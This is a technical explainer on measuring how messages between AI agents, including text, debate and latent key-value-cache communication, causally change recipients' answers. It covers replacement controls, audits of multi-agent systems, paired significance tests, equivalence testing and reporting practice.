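Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done. None of the digit runs succeeded, and rewards in Treasure Hunt did not improve significantly. They explain that in the digit task, a sender can maximise its influence on a given recipient while ignoring its own digit. The influence reward therefore didn't push it to send different symbols for different digits. The listening objective worked better because a recipient that reacts to symbols, even in arbitrary ways, gives the sender something to learn from. When agents trained with this objective, the channel became valuable to the sender before it became valuable to the recipient.

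### What the score can miss

Suppose a planner tells an executor to use the test database when it reaches step nine. The message doesn't change the executor's next action, so one-step CIC is zero, even though the message may later prevent an accident. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, object to CIC as a training objective for this reason. They argue that people often take in information without immediately changing what they do, and that an agent trained to react at once may come to treat messages as commands. In their view, a recipient that hears about something it can't see should act as it would if it had seen it, which sometimes means doing nothing for now.

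Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover the effect of all earlier messages on a single action. They also tested delayed effects more directly. With trained Treasure Hunt agents, they replaced every message after the first 100 steps with the symbol most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the recipient then reached that tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. Measuring an outcome such as arrival time lets experimenters detect a message's effect without knowing which action it will change.

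History can also confound the measure, because an earlier message may have shaped both what the sender says now and what the recipient already plans to do. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold the recipient's internal memory fixed, as well as its current observation. They can reproduce that memory exactly because they built the networks and stored their states at every step. A language model agent's memory is mostly the text in its prompt, but the agent may also have kept notes, edited files or changed a tool's state. The experimenter has to restore all of these before each rerun.

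Above all, CIC does not measure whether a message's influence is beneficial, because the formula includes neither reward nor the correct answer. In the example with L and R, a recipient that copied when it should oppose and opposed when it should copy would also score ln 2 but lose every game. Eccles and colleagues accept that most ways of making actions depend on messages are harmful, and they intended their listening objective only to get agents to use the channel.

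Jaques and colleagues argue that only useful messages would change their recipients' actions, since the recipients learned from the game's reward alone. They add that a sender that lied repeatedly would lose its influence, but that this may not hold when agents meet only once. Language models often work with agents they have never met, so the argument is weak for them. Zhang and Emu, who adapted CIC to models that exchange internal states, separately measure how much a message helps with the task.

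### From symbols to sentences

Ten symbols are easy to list, but text is not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of just ten tokens. Lowe and colleagues suggest using a small sample of messages from the sender's own policy. For K sampled messages and a recipient with context c, the score in one situation becomes

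CIC ≈ (1/K) Σₖ D_KL[ p(a | c, mₖ) ‖ p̄(a | c) ],

where p̄ is the average of the K action distributions.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the recipient has to choose between a few short answers, the experimenter can therefore read its action distribution directly, without generating hundreds of replies. Suppose a coding agent must answer "revise" or "submit", and the experimenter samples four reviews of the same draft. After two of them the probability of "revise" is 0.9, and after the other two it is 0.1. The average is 0.5, and each distribution differs from it by

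0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37,

so the score is 0.37, about half the maximum. But if the draft has an obvious leap-year bug, all four reviews may make the same objection. The score could then be close to zero even if the objection is the only reason the agent revises. Sampling from the sender can only detect the effect of differences between messages that the sender is likely to write.

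Batra and colleagues use token probabilities to measure a shift towards one particular answer. They add the opening of a final-answer line to the recipient's context and read the probabilities of the option letters that could come next. If the recipient previously answered X and a peer answered Y, the adoption margin is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

The experimenter changes the peer's message, recomputes the margin and takes the difference. Suppose a message raises the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of X from 0.7 to 0.5. The margin rises from −1.25 to −0.22, although X is still the more likely answer. The margin can therefore reveal an influence too weak to change the answer and, unlike CIC, shows its direction. But a margin measured before the recipient starts to reason can miss effects that appear only as it works through the problem.

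The same kind of measurement can serve as a training reward. Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates try to vote out a hidden imposter. Before the discussion and between messages, they asked each crewmate whom it would vote for at that moment and allowed only valid votes as answers. These votes did not affect the game. A crewmate earned a reward when its message made the other crewmates more confident about the true imposter. They also trained each crewmate to name the imposter correctly after every message.

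This reward, unlike that of Jaques and colleagues, depends on whether beliefs move towards the truth, which the trainers can check because they know who the imposter is. The resulting crewmates won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also uses separate rewards for reading other players and for influencing them, because a player may work out the hidden roles without persuading anyone, or may swing a vote while holding false beliefs.

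When a model's provider does not release token probabilities, or when the output is a long program whose behavior no single token determines, the experimenter can run the recipient many times and count the outcomes. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) estimates influence this way for models that assign labels. Each model labels an item many times on its own, then many times after receiving information from a peer. The influence score is the average shift in the label probabilities, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always abandons its first decision.

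Counting how often the recipient takes an action gives a less precise estimate of the action's probability than reading that probability directly from the model. With 100 runs per condition and a true probability near one half, each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 7 points. A score that compares the recipient's behavior before and after a message also needs a control with no peer, because some of the shift might have happened without the peer's influence.

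## Choosing what to put in the message's place

An experimenter who reruns the coding agent has to decide what to replace the reviewer's objection with. It could be nothing, a paragraph of filler, a review of another program, or the same review with the opposite verdict. These replacements can give very different results for the same agent and objection, because each changes a different part of the input.

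### Why deletion alone misleads

Deleting the message shows how the system would perform without it, which a builder needs to know before removing an agent. But deletion is a poor test of whether the recipient used the message's content, because it also changes the form of the input. Without the review, the prompt is shorter and has one fewer turn. If the instructions still tell the coding agent to address the review below, the agent may ask for the missing review instead of submitting code. Its success rate would then fall even if the review contained no information.

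Language models often change their answers when irrelevant details of the input change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, gave models multiple-choice questions, then moved every answer option along by one position. This changed 6.69% to 75.20% of the answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Running the original input again reproduced every output, so random variation between runs was not the cause.

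Some of these changes correct wrong answers, which can look like useful communication. Li and colleagues counted the questions that a recipient got right in at least one of several runs, both with a helper's messages and with uninformative inputs, such as rotated options or a message about another question. After they matched how many answers each kind of input changed, the uninformative inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the messages' gain over the recipient alone. They caution that this figure does not measure how much of the gain from the helper's messages came from their content.

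Agents that share internal states provide a more precise measurement of the problem. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it consults when it writes. A sender can pass its cache to a recipient, which then continues as if it had done the reading itself. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, replaced these caches while Qwen3-8B answered 500 medical exam questions, with five runs per condition:

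| Cache given to the recipient | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sender's cache for this question | 75.20% |
| The sender's cache for another question | 74.80% |
| None | 64.20% |
| Same size, filled with zeros | 60.52% |

Replacing the right cache with one from another question lowered the score by only 0.40 points, while removing the cache lowered it by 11 points. An experimenter who only removed the cache might attribute the whole loss to useful medical reasoning passed on by the sender. The gap of 14.68 points between the right cache and the zeros consists of 3.68 points of damage from the zeros, 10.60 points from having any well-formed cache, and 0.40 points from having the right one. Part of the 10.60 points came from formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 with the right cache.

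Blanking a message can do even more damage than removing it. When Mistral-Nemo-12B solved school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, replacing the cache it received as a message with zeros cut its accuracy from 79.20% to about 1%, while substituting another problem's cache left accuracy at 80.32%. Deleting the message can also make its sender look harmful. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored 95.64% without a cache and 88.28% with one, but a cache from the wrong question lowered its score just as much.

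Experimenters can also change the instructions by accident when they remove a message. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) has separate prompts for debaters that can see their peers' responses and debaters that can't. The first tells the agent to rederive the key steps, then consider only specific objections from its peers. The second tells it to find its least certain step and rederive it from scratch. Comparing agents under these two prompts would mix the effect of the peers' messages with that of the different instructions.

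### Reconsidering alone, and closing other paths

Even with identical instructions, the experimenter needs the no-peer control to account for the recipient's extra chance to think. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, show how much this matters. They had teams of ten agents work on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, for three rounds before a vote:

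| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 25.6% | 24.7% |
| Debate | 58.8% | 20.7% |
| Peers' reasoning from unrelated problems | 63.2% | 31.3% |
| Revision with no peers | 61.0% | 48.3% |

With Qwen, debating agents scored 33 points higher than one agent answering once, but agents that never saw a peer's response did slightly better than the debaters. The control has to match the number of agents, the number of rounds and the vote, because even without communication, a vote over ten answers can beat a single answer.

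The Ministral results, from only 100 problems, show why one control may not be enough. Debate scored 28 points below revision with no peers, but only 11 points below the teams that read unrelated reasoning. Putting any peer reasoning in the prompt, whatever it was about, lowered the score by the remaining 17 points.

The experimenter also has to close every other path between the agents, such as the recipient's own earlier replies, shared notes, test reports, summaries of the conversation, or a third agent that repeats the objection. Some systems send a short text together with a cache, so swapping only the text leaves most of what the sender passed on in place. Zhang and Emu check for such leaks by preventing the recipient from reading the message. Swapping one message for another should then make no difference, and any remaining effect must come from another path or a fault in the experiment.

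### Replacing the whole message

Replacing the message with neutral filler of the same length keeps the prompt roughly the same size, so the test can show whether the message did more than take up space or give the model extra tokens to process. But filler rarely looks like a message from another agent, so the recipient may still react to its strangeness or to the lack of an answer.

Filler and unrelated reasoning can have quite different effects. Batra and colleagues tested how soon debaters settle on an answer by replacing Qwen3.5-9B's written reasoning with repetitions of "Let me work through this carefully." The early choice still predicted the final answer much better in debate than in the no-peer control, and the gap stayed about the same. When they instead inserted the model's reasoning about another question, the gap fell from 43.0 points to 4.6. An experimenter who tried only filler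 would have missed how easily other text could disrupt the model's choice.

Replacing the message with one from another test case, such as a different question or programming task, is usually a better way to isolate the effect of content. The replacement has the sender's style and a realistic form, but its content is about the other case. If the recipient does equally well with either message, it gained nothing from the content specific to its own case.

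The borrowed message in this comparison may still help the recipient, because reasoning about one arithmetic problem can contain routines that work for another, as Bertalanič and Fortuna point out. The test then underestimates the original message's total value, although it still measures the value of content specific to the item. The borrowed message may also mislead the recipient, for example by recommending option B when the correct answer is C. Or the recipient may ignore the message because it is clearly irrelevant, such as a review of a sorting routine when the task is about dates. Drawing several messages from similar items and recording the answer each one supports makes these problems easier to detect.

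Another choice is to have the recipient write the message itself, in the same format and with as much computation as the sender used. This tests whether a separate agent contributes anything the recipient could not produce alone. A coding agent that does just as well with its own review as with the reviewer's has not necessarily ignored the reviewer. If both agents are copies of one model and have the same information, their reviews may be equally useful.

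### Changing one part of the message

To test whether the recipient follows the sender's verdict, the experimenter can reverse the verdict and rewrite the argument to support it. The reviewer would then explain why the date function handles leap years correctly. Because this replaces a correct objection with false reassurance, a fall in performance combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. To separate the two effects, the experimenter also needs a comparison with a neutral message.

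The experimenter can also keep the argument and change only the conclusion line. For example, a review might explain the leap-year bug in detail and then recommend approval. This tests whether the recipient follows the argument or the conclusion when the two conflict. However, the contradiction may prompt the recipient to work out the answer itself, so an unchanged decision does not show that it ignores conclusions in ordinary, consistent messages.

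To test which part of a peer's message influences the recipient, an experimenter can keep only the answer or only the reasoning. Batra and colleagues made an answer-only version by reducing each peer's response to its final-answer line, and a reasoning-only version by removing that line. But reasoning often reveals the answer before the last line. An experimenter also can't assume that the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole message, since they did so for only one of the three models in that study.

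Finally, the experimenter can keep every word and change the stated author. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on the recipient's previous answer and a peer's answer. Each model favoured whichever text was labelled as its own, by between 0.75 and 1.30 on the adoption margin. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt shifted the margin by less than 0.04. The swap changes two labels at once, so it doesn't separate trust in one's own answer from distrust of a peer's. In another test, the researchers described the peer as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. The descriptions were all the same length in tokens. The track record had more influence than the title in all three models.

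### Zhang and Emu's audit

Zhang and Emu combine several of these replacements in one audit of LatentMAS, a system in which copies of the same model pass their key-value caches from one agent to the next. They change only the sender's part of the cache, after the sender has finished building its message and before the recipient receives it.

The recipient gets the sender's message for the current item, a message of similar length from another item, a message that it generated itself, or none. From these four conditions and the message itself, Zhang and Emu define five measures:

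| Measure | Comparison | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer is correct | Mutual information |
| Positive listening | This item's message and no message | Change in the recipient's token probabilities |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | This item's message and another item's | Change in the recipient's token probabilities |
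| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | This item's message and another item's | Difference in accuracy |
| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | This item's message and the recipient's own | Difference in accuracy |

Only the last two measures show whether the message helped. Let U_cur be the recipient's accuracy with the current item's message, U_oth its accuracy with another item's message, and U₀ its accuracy with none. Then

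U_cur − U₀ = (U_oth − U₀) + (U_cur − U_oth).

The left side is the overall effect of the message. The first term on the right is the part that another item's message also produces, and the second is CAG. The equation always holds because U_oth cancels, so it needs no assumption about how the two effects work inside the model.

The audit covered Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Effects are in percentage points:

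| Benchmark and model | Items | Runs | Overall effect | Kept by another item's message | Due to this item's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

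In the first row, receiving a cache hurt the smaller model, but the content specific to the problem recovered most of the loss. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. If the experimenter had only removed the message, this result would have looked like a failure to communicate. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but a message about a different problem would also have produced more than half of that gain.

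These estimates are imprecise. The 15-point gain is nine problems out of 60 in a single run, and the interval for the 6.67 points due to content runs from 0.42 to 12.50. All the ARC-Challenge intervals include zero. The audit also cannot establish that any effect is negligible, because none of the CAG or SSG intervals that Zhang and Emu plot lies within their margin of one point either way.

Cheng and colleagues tested the same system on GSM8K with 500 problems and five runs per condition. Their averages for Qwen3-4B can be split in the same way:

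−1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52.

Both parts have the same sign as in the smaller audit but are much closer to zero. For Qwen3-8B, the equivalent calculation gives +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00. The apparent harm from the right content at 8B, −2.29 points in Zhang and Emu's data, may therefore have been due to chance, although the two studies used different problems.

The self-substitution gap and CAG lead to different conclusions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did better with the sender's message than with another problem's, but 2.00 points worse than with its own. The interval for the 2.00-point difference includes zero, so a separate sender may have added nothing. On MATH-500, the gap for Qwen3-8B was +10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00, but CAG was only +1.88. These figures imply that the model scored about 8 points lower with its own messages than with messages about other problems. With 40 problems,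 that is about three answers, too few to support an explanation.

Changes in token probabilities did not predict changes in accuracy. The probabilities for the first token of Qwen3-8B's reply depended much more on whether it had a message than on which message it had. In some MATH-500 runs, accuracy rose even though these probabilities changed very little, while large changes on the other two benchmarks did not guarantee any gain. Zhang and Emu report no results for positive signalling, so the audit doesn't show whether the messages revealed when the sender was right.

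### When agents exchange no text

*Beyond tokens* (2026) defines latent communication as passing a model's internal numbers to another model without turning them into words. People cannot read these messages, and a classifier can test them only for positive signalling. Replacing the message is therefore the main way to learn whether the recipient used it.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked answer. While two agents were still revising, each sent four vectors of 128 numbers to the other. In one task, the first agent knew which of ten slots it needed a code for, and the second had the table of codes. The first had to tell the second the slot before the second could send back the right code.

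The first agent answered correctly 100.0% of the time with the real messages, 9.8% with none and 0.0% with messages from another item. When the researchers then changed a code in the second agent's table and left the first agent's input alone, the first agent gave the new code every time. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because damage to the input could also lower accuracy but would not produce the new code.

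Their second task used QASC, a set of science questions that require two facts, with one fact given to each agent. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. Gazzaev and colleagues report a content effect of 34.0 points. Splitting the overall gain as Zhang and Emu do gives

+8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0.

Most of the 34 points reflect harm from the wrong message rather than help from the right one. The researchers took the replacements from questions with a different correct option and had trained the messages to preserve the answer label, so a swapped message could push the recipient toward a wrong option. The result still shows that the recipient used the content. It does not show whether agents would communicate this way without such training, because the researchers trained a separate channel for each task, and their first attempts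 to reuse one on a different task brought no detectable benefit.

Training can also create the sensitivity that a replacement test detects. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a recipient to respond differently to messages from its own task and from other tasks. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.48% of the time with the right message, 62.14% with none and 61.43% with another task's message. When the researchers left out the part of training that rewarded this distinction, success with the right message fell to 58.81%, and they concluded that the recipient had learned to ignore the messages.

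The same study shows the risk of replacing a message with random numbers. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, success was 61.19% with the real message and 50.48% with none. Applying a random rotation to the message, which scrambles its individual numbers, left success at 59.05%, but substituting random numbers with a similar statistical spread cut it to 13.81%. An experimenter could conclude that the content hardly mattered or that it was essential, depending on the kind of noise used.

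If a replacement makes no difference, either the recipient didn't need the message or the channel didn't work. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender facts that the recipient could not know. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up code word, and the recipient had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant pairs, it scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. When it received a cache from another question, it gave the answer that fitted that cache about 64% of the time.

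So the recipient could read a cache, and a broken channel does not explain the tiny effect of content on the medical questions. Two other systems did worse on the same test with made-up pairs. KVComm, which passes on only some of the model's layers, gained 7 to 11 points from having the right cache instead of another question's. C2C, which translates one model's cache into a form another model can use, showed no consistent gain, although its recipient answered almost perfectly when it got the facts as text. These results apply to the released configurations tested, and each system might do better with other models or training.

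The choice of replacement follows from the question:

| Question | Replacement or control | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| How would the system perform without the message? | Delete it and keep the instructions the same | The recipient may fail because the input looks incomplete |
| Do other agents' messages add anything to reconsidering alone? | No-peer control with the same number of agents, rounds and votes | The prompt may also contain different instructions |
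| Does the message do more than take up space? | Neutral filler of equal length | Filler may not resemble a real message |
| Does the recipient use content specific to this item? | Messages from several other items | They may contain useful methods or misleading answers |
| Is a separate sender necessary? | A message the recipient writes with the same computation | Equal results do not mean the recipient ignored the sender |
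| Does the recipient follow the verdict? | The opposite conclusion with a matching argument | Losing good advice and gaining bad advice have a combined effect |
| Does the recipient follow the argument or the conclusion when they conflict? | The same argument with a different conclusion line | The contradiction may change how the recipient works |
| Does the answer or the reasoning have more influence? | Answer-only and reasoning-only versions | The reasoning may reveal the answer |
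| Does the source matter? | The same text with another stated author | The text's position or several labels may change too |
| Can a channel without text carry a particular fact? | A message built after changing a fact only the sender can see | Success does not show that the recipient needs the channel in ordinary tasks |

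## Analysing the results, with a worked example

In this invented example, an experimenter tests a system of two agents on 400 multiple-choice questions. The sender studies each question and writes a message, and the recipient gives the answer. The recipient answers 280 questions correctly (70%) without a message, 268 (67%) with a message about another question, and 304 (76%) with the message written for that question. The experimenter also repeats the run without a message to see how much the recipient's answers vary by chance.

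The two runs without a message give different answers to 48 questions (12%). The first of these runs and the run with the real message give different answers to 100 questions (25%). Of those 100 answers, 44 went from wrong to correct, 20 from correct to wrong, and 36 from one wrong answer to another.

### More change than chance

Answers changed 25 − 12 = 13 percentage points more often than ordinary variation would explain. This is evidence that receiving the message changed the recipient's answers, but it doesn't show whether the content mattered or whether the answers improved.

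The 13 points are not the share of questions that the message affected, because a message can also make the recipient more consistent. Suppose that, without the message, the recipient answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, but always chooses A after reading it. Two runs without the message would differ 48% of the time, while a run without it and a run with it would differ only 40% of the time. The excess would be −8 points even though the message changed how the recipient answers.

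A second run with the real message solves this problem. The experimenter can then subtract the average of the two rerun rates, here (48 + 0)/2 = 24%, which gives an excess of 16 points. If pₐ and qₐ are the probabilities of answer a without and with the message, this version of the excess equals

½ Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²,

which is zero only if the message leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Did the answers improve?

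The overall gain splits into the effect of receiving another question's message and the effect of the right content:

6 = −3 + 9.

To judge whether chance could explain these figures, the experimenter counts the questions whose correctness changed:

| Comparison | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, then another question's | 28 | 40 | −3 points |
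| Another question's message, then the real one | 64 | 28 | +9 points |
| No message, then the real one | 44 | 20 | +6 points |

McNemar's test uses only these two counts, b and c. If the real message made no difference to accuracy, random variation would still change some answers, but a change would be as likely to go one way as the other. The 64 changes in the last row would then be like 64 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

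z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (44 − 20) / √64 = 3.0,

and a result at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends either this version of the test or the "mid-p" version, which is based on exact coin-toss probabilities. It advises against the traditional exact test, which misses too many real effects because its false-alarm rate barely exceeded 3% when it should have been 5%. For 44 against 20, the three versions give p-values of 0.0027, 0.0026 and 0.0037, so the choice makes no practical difference here.

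A p-value doesn't show how large the gain might be. For that, the experimenter needs a confidence interval, and Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the usual one for paired data along with twelve alternatives. With n questions, the 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The 95% confidence interval here is 0.06 ± 1.96 × √62.56 / 400, or about 2 to 10 points. Treating the two conditions as separate sets of questions would give −0.1 to 12.1 points, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because most questions are either easy for the recipient in both conditions or hard in both.

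The same formula gives an interval of 4.4 to 13.6 points for the 9-point effect of content, and −7.0 to 1.0 points for the 3-point loss from another question's message. It also applies to the 13-point excess, with b and c as the numbers of questions that changed in one comparison but not the other. That interval is widest if no question changed in both comparisons, and even then it runs from about 7 to 19 points.

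The 6-point gain is a reason to send the message rather than nothing. It does not show that the system needs a second agent, because the test included neither a no-peer control nor a message written by the recipient itself. The 9-point gain shows that content specific to the question helped. The 3-point loss may be due to chance. The 36 changes between wrong answers are evidence that the messages influenced the recipients, but not that they helped.

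### Why "no significant effect" is not enough

Suppose the experimenter had used only 100 questions and found the same rates, with 11 answers going from wrong to correct and 5 from correct to wrong. The gain would still be 6 points, but z would be 1.5 and the p-value 0.13. This would not show that the message had no effect, because 100 questions are too few to reliably detect a gain of that size.

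This mistake is common. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all because a result was non-significant. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call it one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. A builder might choose 2 points because a smaller gain would not justify paying for a second agent. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +2 points or more and the other against an effect of −2 points or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the effect as negligible. Equivalently, the 90% interval must lie entirely between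 −2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

For the 3-point loss, the 90% interval runs from −6.4 to 0.4 points. It includes zero but extends well beyond the margin of −2, so the result is undetermined. With enough data, an effect can be significantly different from zero and still fall inside the margin.

Even a test in which nothing changes can be inconclusive. If no answer switches between correct and incorrect, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, which a small sample cannot justify. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives an interval that works in this case. With 50 questions and no changes, its 90% interval runs from −5.1 to +5.1 percentage points.

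### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Suppose the true average effect is zero, but 16% of answers change correctness between the two conditions, as in the comparison of no message with the real one. Each question scores +1 if its answer becomes correct, −1 if it becomes wrong and 0 otherwise. These scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.16, so their standard deviation is 0.4 and the standard error of their average over n questions is 0.4/√n.

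The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed average. To fit inside a margin of 0.02, the average must therefore lie within

0.02 − 1.645 × 0.4/√n

of zero. For 80% power, this must happen in 80% of experiments. A normally distributed average lies within 1.282 standard errors of its true value 80% of the time, so the requirement is

0.02 − 1.645 × 0.4/√n ≥ 1.282 × 0.4/√n.

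Solving for n gives

n ≥ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.16 / 0.02² ≈ 3,400.

The formula matches the one in Lakens. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of questions needed, and a true effect slightly different from zero would also increase that number. With 400 questions, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 5.9 points.

### Repeated runs and related questions

Running each question several times can reduce the number of questions needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the average difference between two conditions with K runs each as

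(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n.

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure the random variation between runs in each condition, and ω² measures how much the true effect differs from question to question. If the message has no effect on any question, ω² is zero and the other two terms add up to 0.16 when K is 1. Nine runs per condition would then reduce the number of questions needed to about 380. But if the message helps on some questions and harms on others, ω² stays the same however many runs the experimenter adds.

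In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models and found that random variation between runs was usually the larger source of uncertainty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and also averaging over runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Comparisons of messages may behave differently, but the recipient is the same model in both conditions, which should favour pairing.

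After averaging, the experimenter has one score per question and condition, often a fraction, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The experimenter instead calculates the standard error from how much the difference between conditions varies across questions. Treating nine runs of 400 questions as 3,600 independent results would make the interval too narrow. Basing the interval only on how much the overall score varies between runs would also make it too narrow, as Wang points out, because that ignores the chance that other questions would have given a different result.

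Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions. It may not remove the randomness either. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 22.4% of pairs of answers from identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed at temperature zero.

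Results can also be related because several agents answer the same question or the test includes several paraphrases of it. If the 400 results came from 80 questions with five agents each, and the five always changed together, there would be only 80 independent observations. The interval for the 6-point gain would widen to about −3 to 15 points. Hao and colleagues handle this by resampling whole questions, keeping all five agents' answers together. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading benchmark. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements paired comparisons and the correction for related questions.

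### Cancelling effects, ceilings and unreadable answers

A message can change what recipients do even when its effect on accuracy is negligible. Hao and colleagues compared five agents that read one another's reasoning with the same agents reconsidering alone. With the peers' reasoning, 107 of 4,900 majority answers were newly correct and 107 were newly wrong. The difference in accuracy was 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to +0.59, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. Yet 214 majority answers had changed between right and wrong, though these counts alone can't show whether the peers' reasoning or random variation caused the changes.

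Running each condition twice would help distinguish consistent effects from random changes. The experimenter pairs the runs, one from each condition, and for each question multiplies the score difference in the first pair by the score difference in the second. The product averages zero if the changes are random, and is positive if the message has a consistent effect, whether it helps or harms. If a message always fixes 5 questions in 100 and always ruins 5 others, the average product is 0.10.

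An effect may also be confined to one kind of question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured whether further training changes a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted most clearly, while the overall score did not change. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, because testing them on the same data used to choose them would exaggerate the effect.

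If the recipient is already highly accurate without a message, a message can't improve its accuracy much. In the worked test, the recipient got 120 questions wrong without a message. With the real message, it corrected 44 of them (37%) but lost 20 of the 280 it had right (7%). If it had started at 98%, even a perfect message could have added only 2 points. Zhang and Emu included the harder MATH-500 problems in their audit to reduce this risk. If a test keeps only the questions that the recipient first got wrong, the comparison needs a fresh run without the message, because the recipient will get some of them right by chance on a second attempt.

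Outputs that the scoring program cannot read should stay in the analysis. Suppose 20 of the 120 wrong answers without a message were unreadable, while every output with the real message was readable. Dropping those 20 would raise accuracy without a message from 70% to 73.7% and shrink the gain from 6 points to 2.3. Zhang and Emu keep such outputs and score them as zero. The number of unreadable outputs in each condition also matters, since part of a gain may come only from more readable formatting. When counting answer changes, the experimenter can treat "no readable answer" as a separate answer.

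### What to report

A report of a message intervention should state:

- how many questions it used, how the experimenter chose them, and how many runs each condition had at what temperature;
- what replaced the message, and what stayed fixed;
- how often answers changed between identical runs, and how often between conditions;
- accuracy in every condition, with the number of changes from wrong to correct, from correct to wrong and between wrong answers;
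- the paired difference and its interval, including any allowance for related questions;
- the margin for a negligible effect, the reason for it, and whether the experimenter set it before seeing the results;
- how many outputs were unreadable in each condition, and how they were scored.

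## Whether debating models change each other's answers

Messages between debating models usually have some effect on the recipients. However, many of the answer changes in a debate would have happened without peers, because models often change their answers when simply asked to think again. Peer influence often looks more like copying than persuasion, with the recipient adopting an answer because several others gave it, often before writing any reasoning of its own.

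### How a debate runs

In most peer debates, agents answer alone and then revise after reading one another's responses. Du and colleagues introduced this procedure, mainly using three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds.

In one illustration, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answers 225, and the second correctly answers 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrects the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, and answers 560. In the next round, it writes that it agrees with the second agent and answers 595. The second agent seems to have persuaded the first, but nobody knows what the first would have answered if the program had only asked it to check its work twice.

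Du and colleagues noticed that the agents were rather agreeable and suspected that training on human feedback was why. They made the agents more stubborn by changing the prompt to present the other agents' opinions as additional advice rather than as the basis for a new answer. The more stubborn agents debated for longer and reached better answers.

On arithmetic problems, debate raised accuracy to 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for one agent, 72.1% for one agent that reviewed its own answer, and 69.0% for a vote among several agents. No comparison had several agents each review their own answer before voting, so debate's gain over these methods could come partly from combining review with voting.

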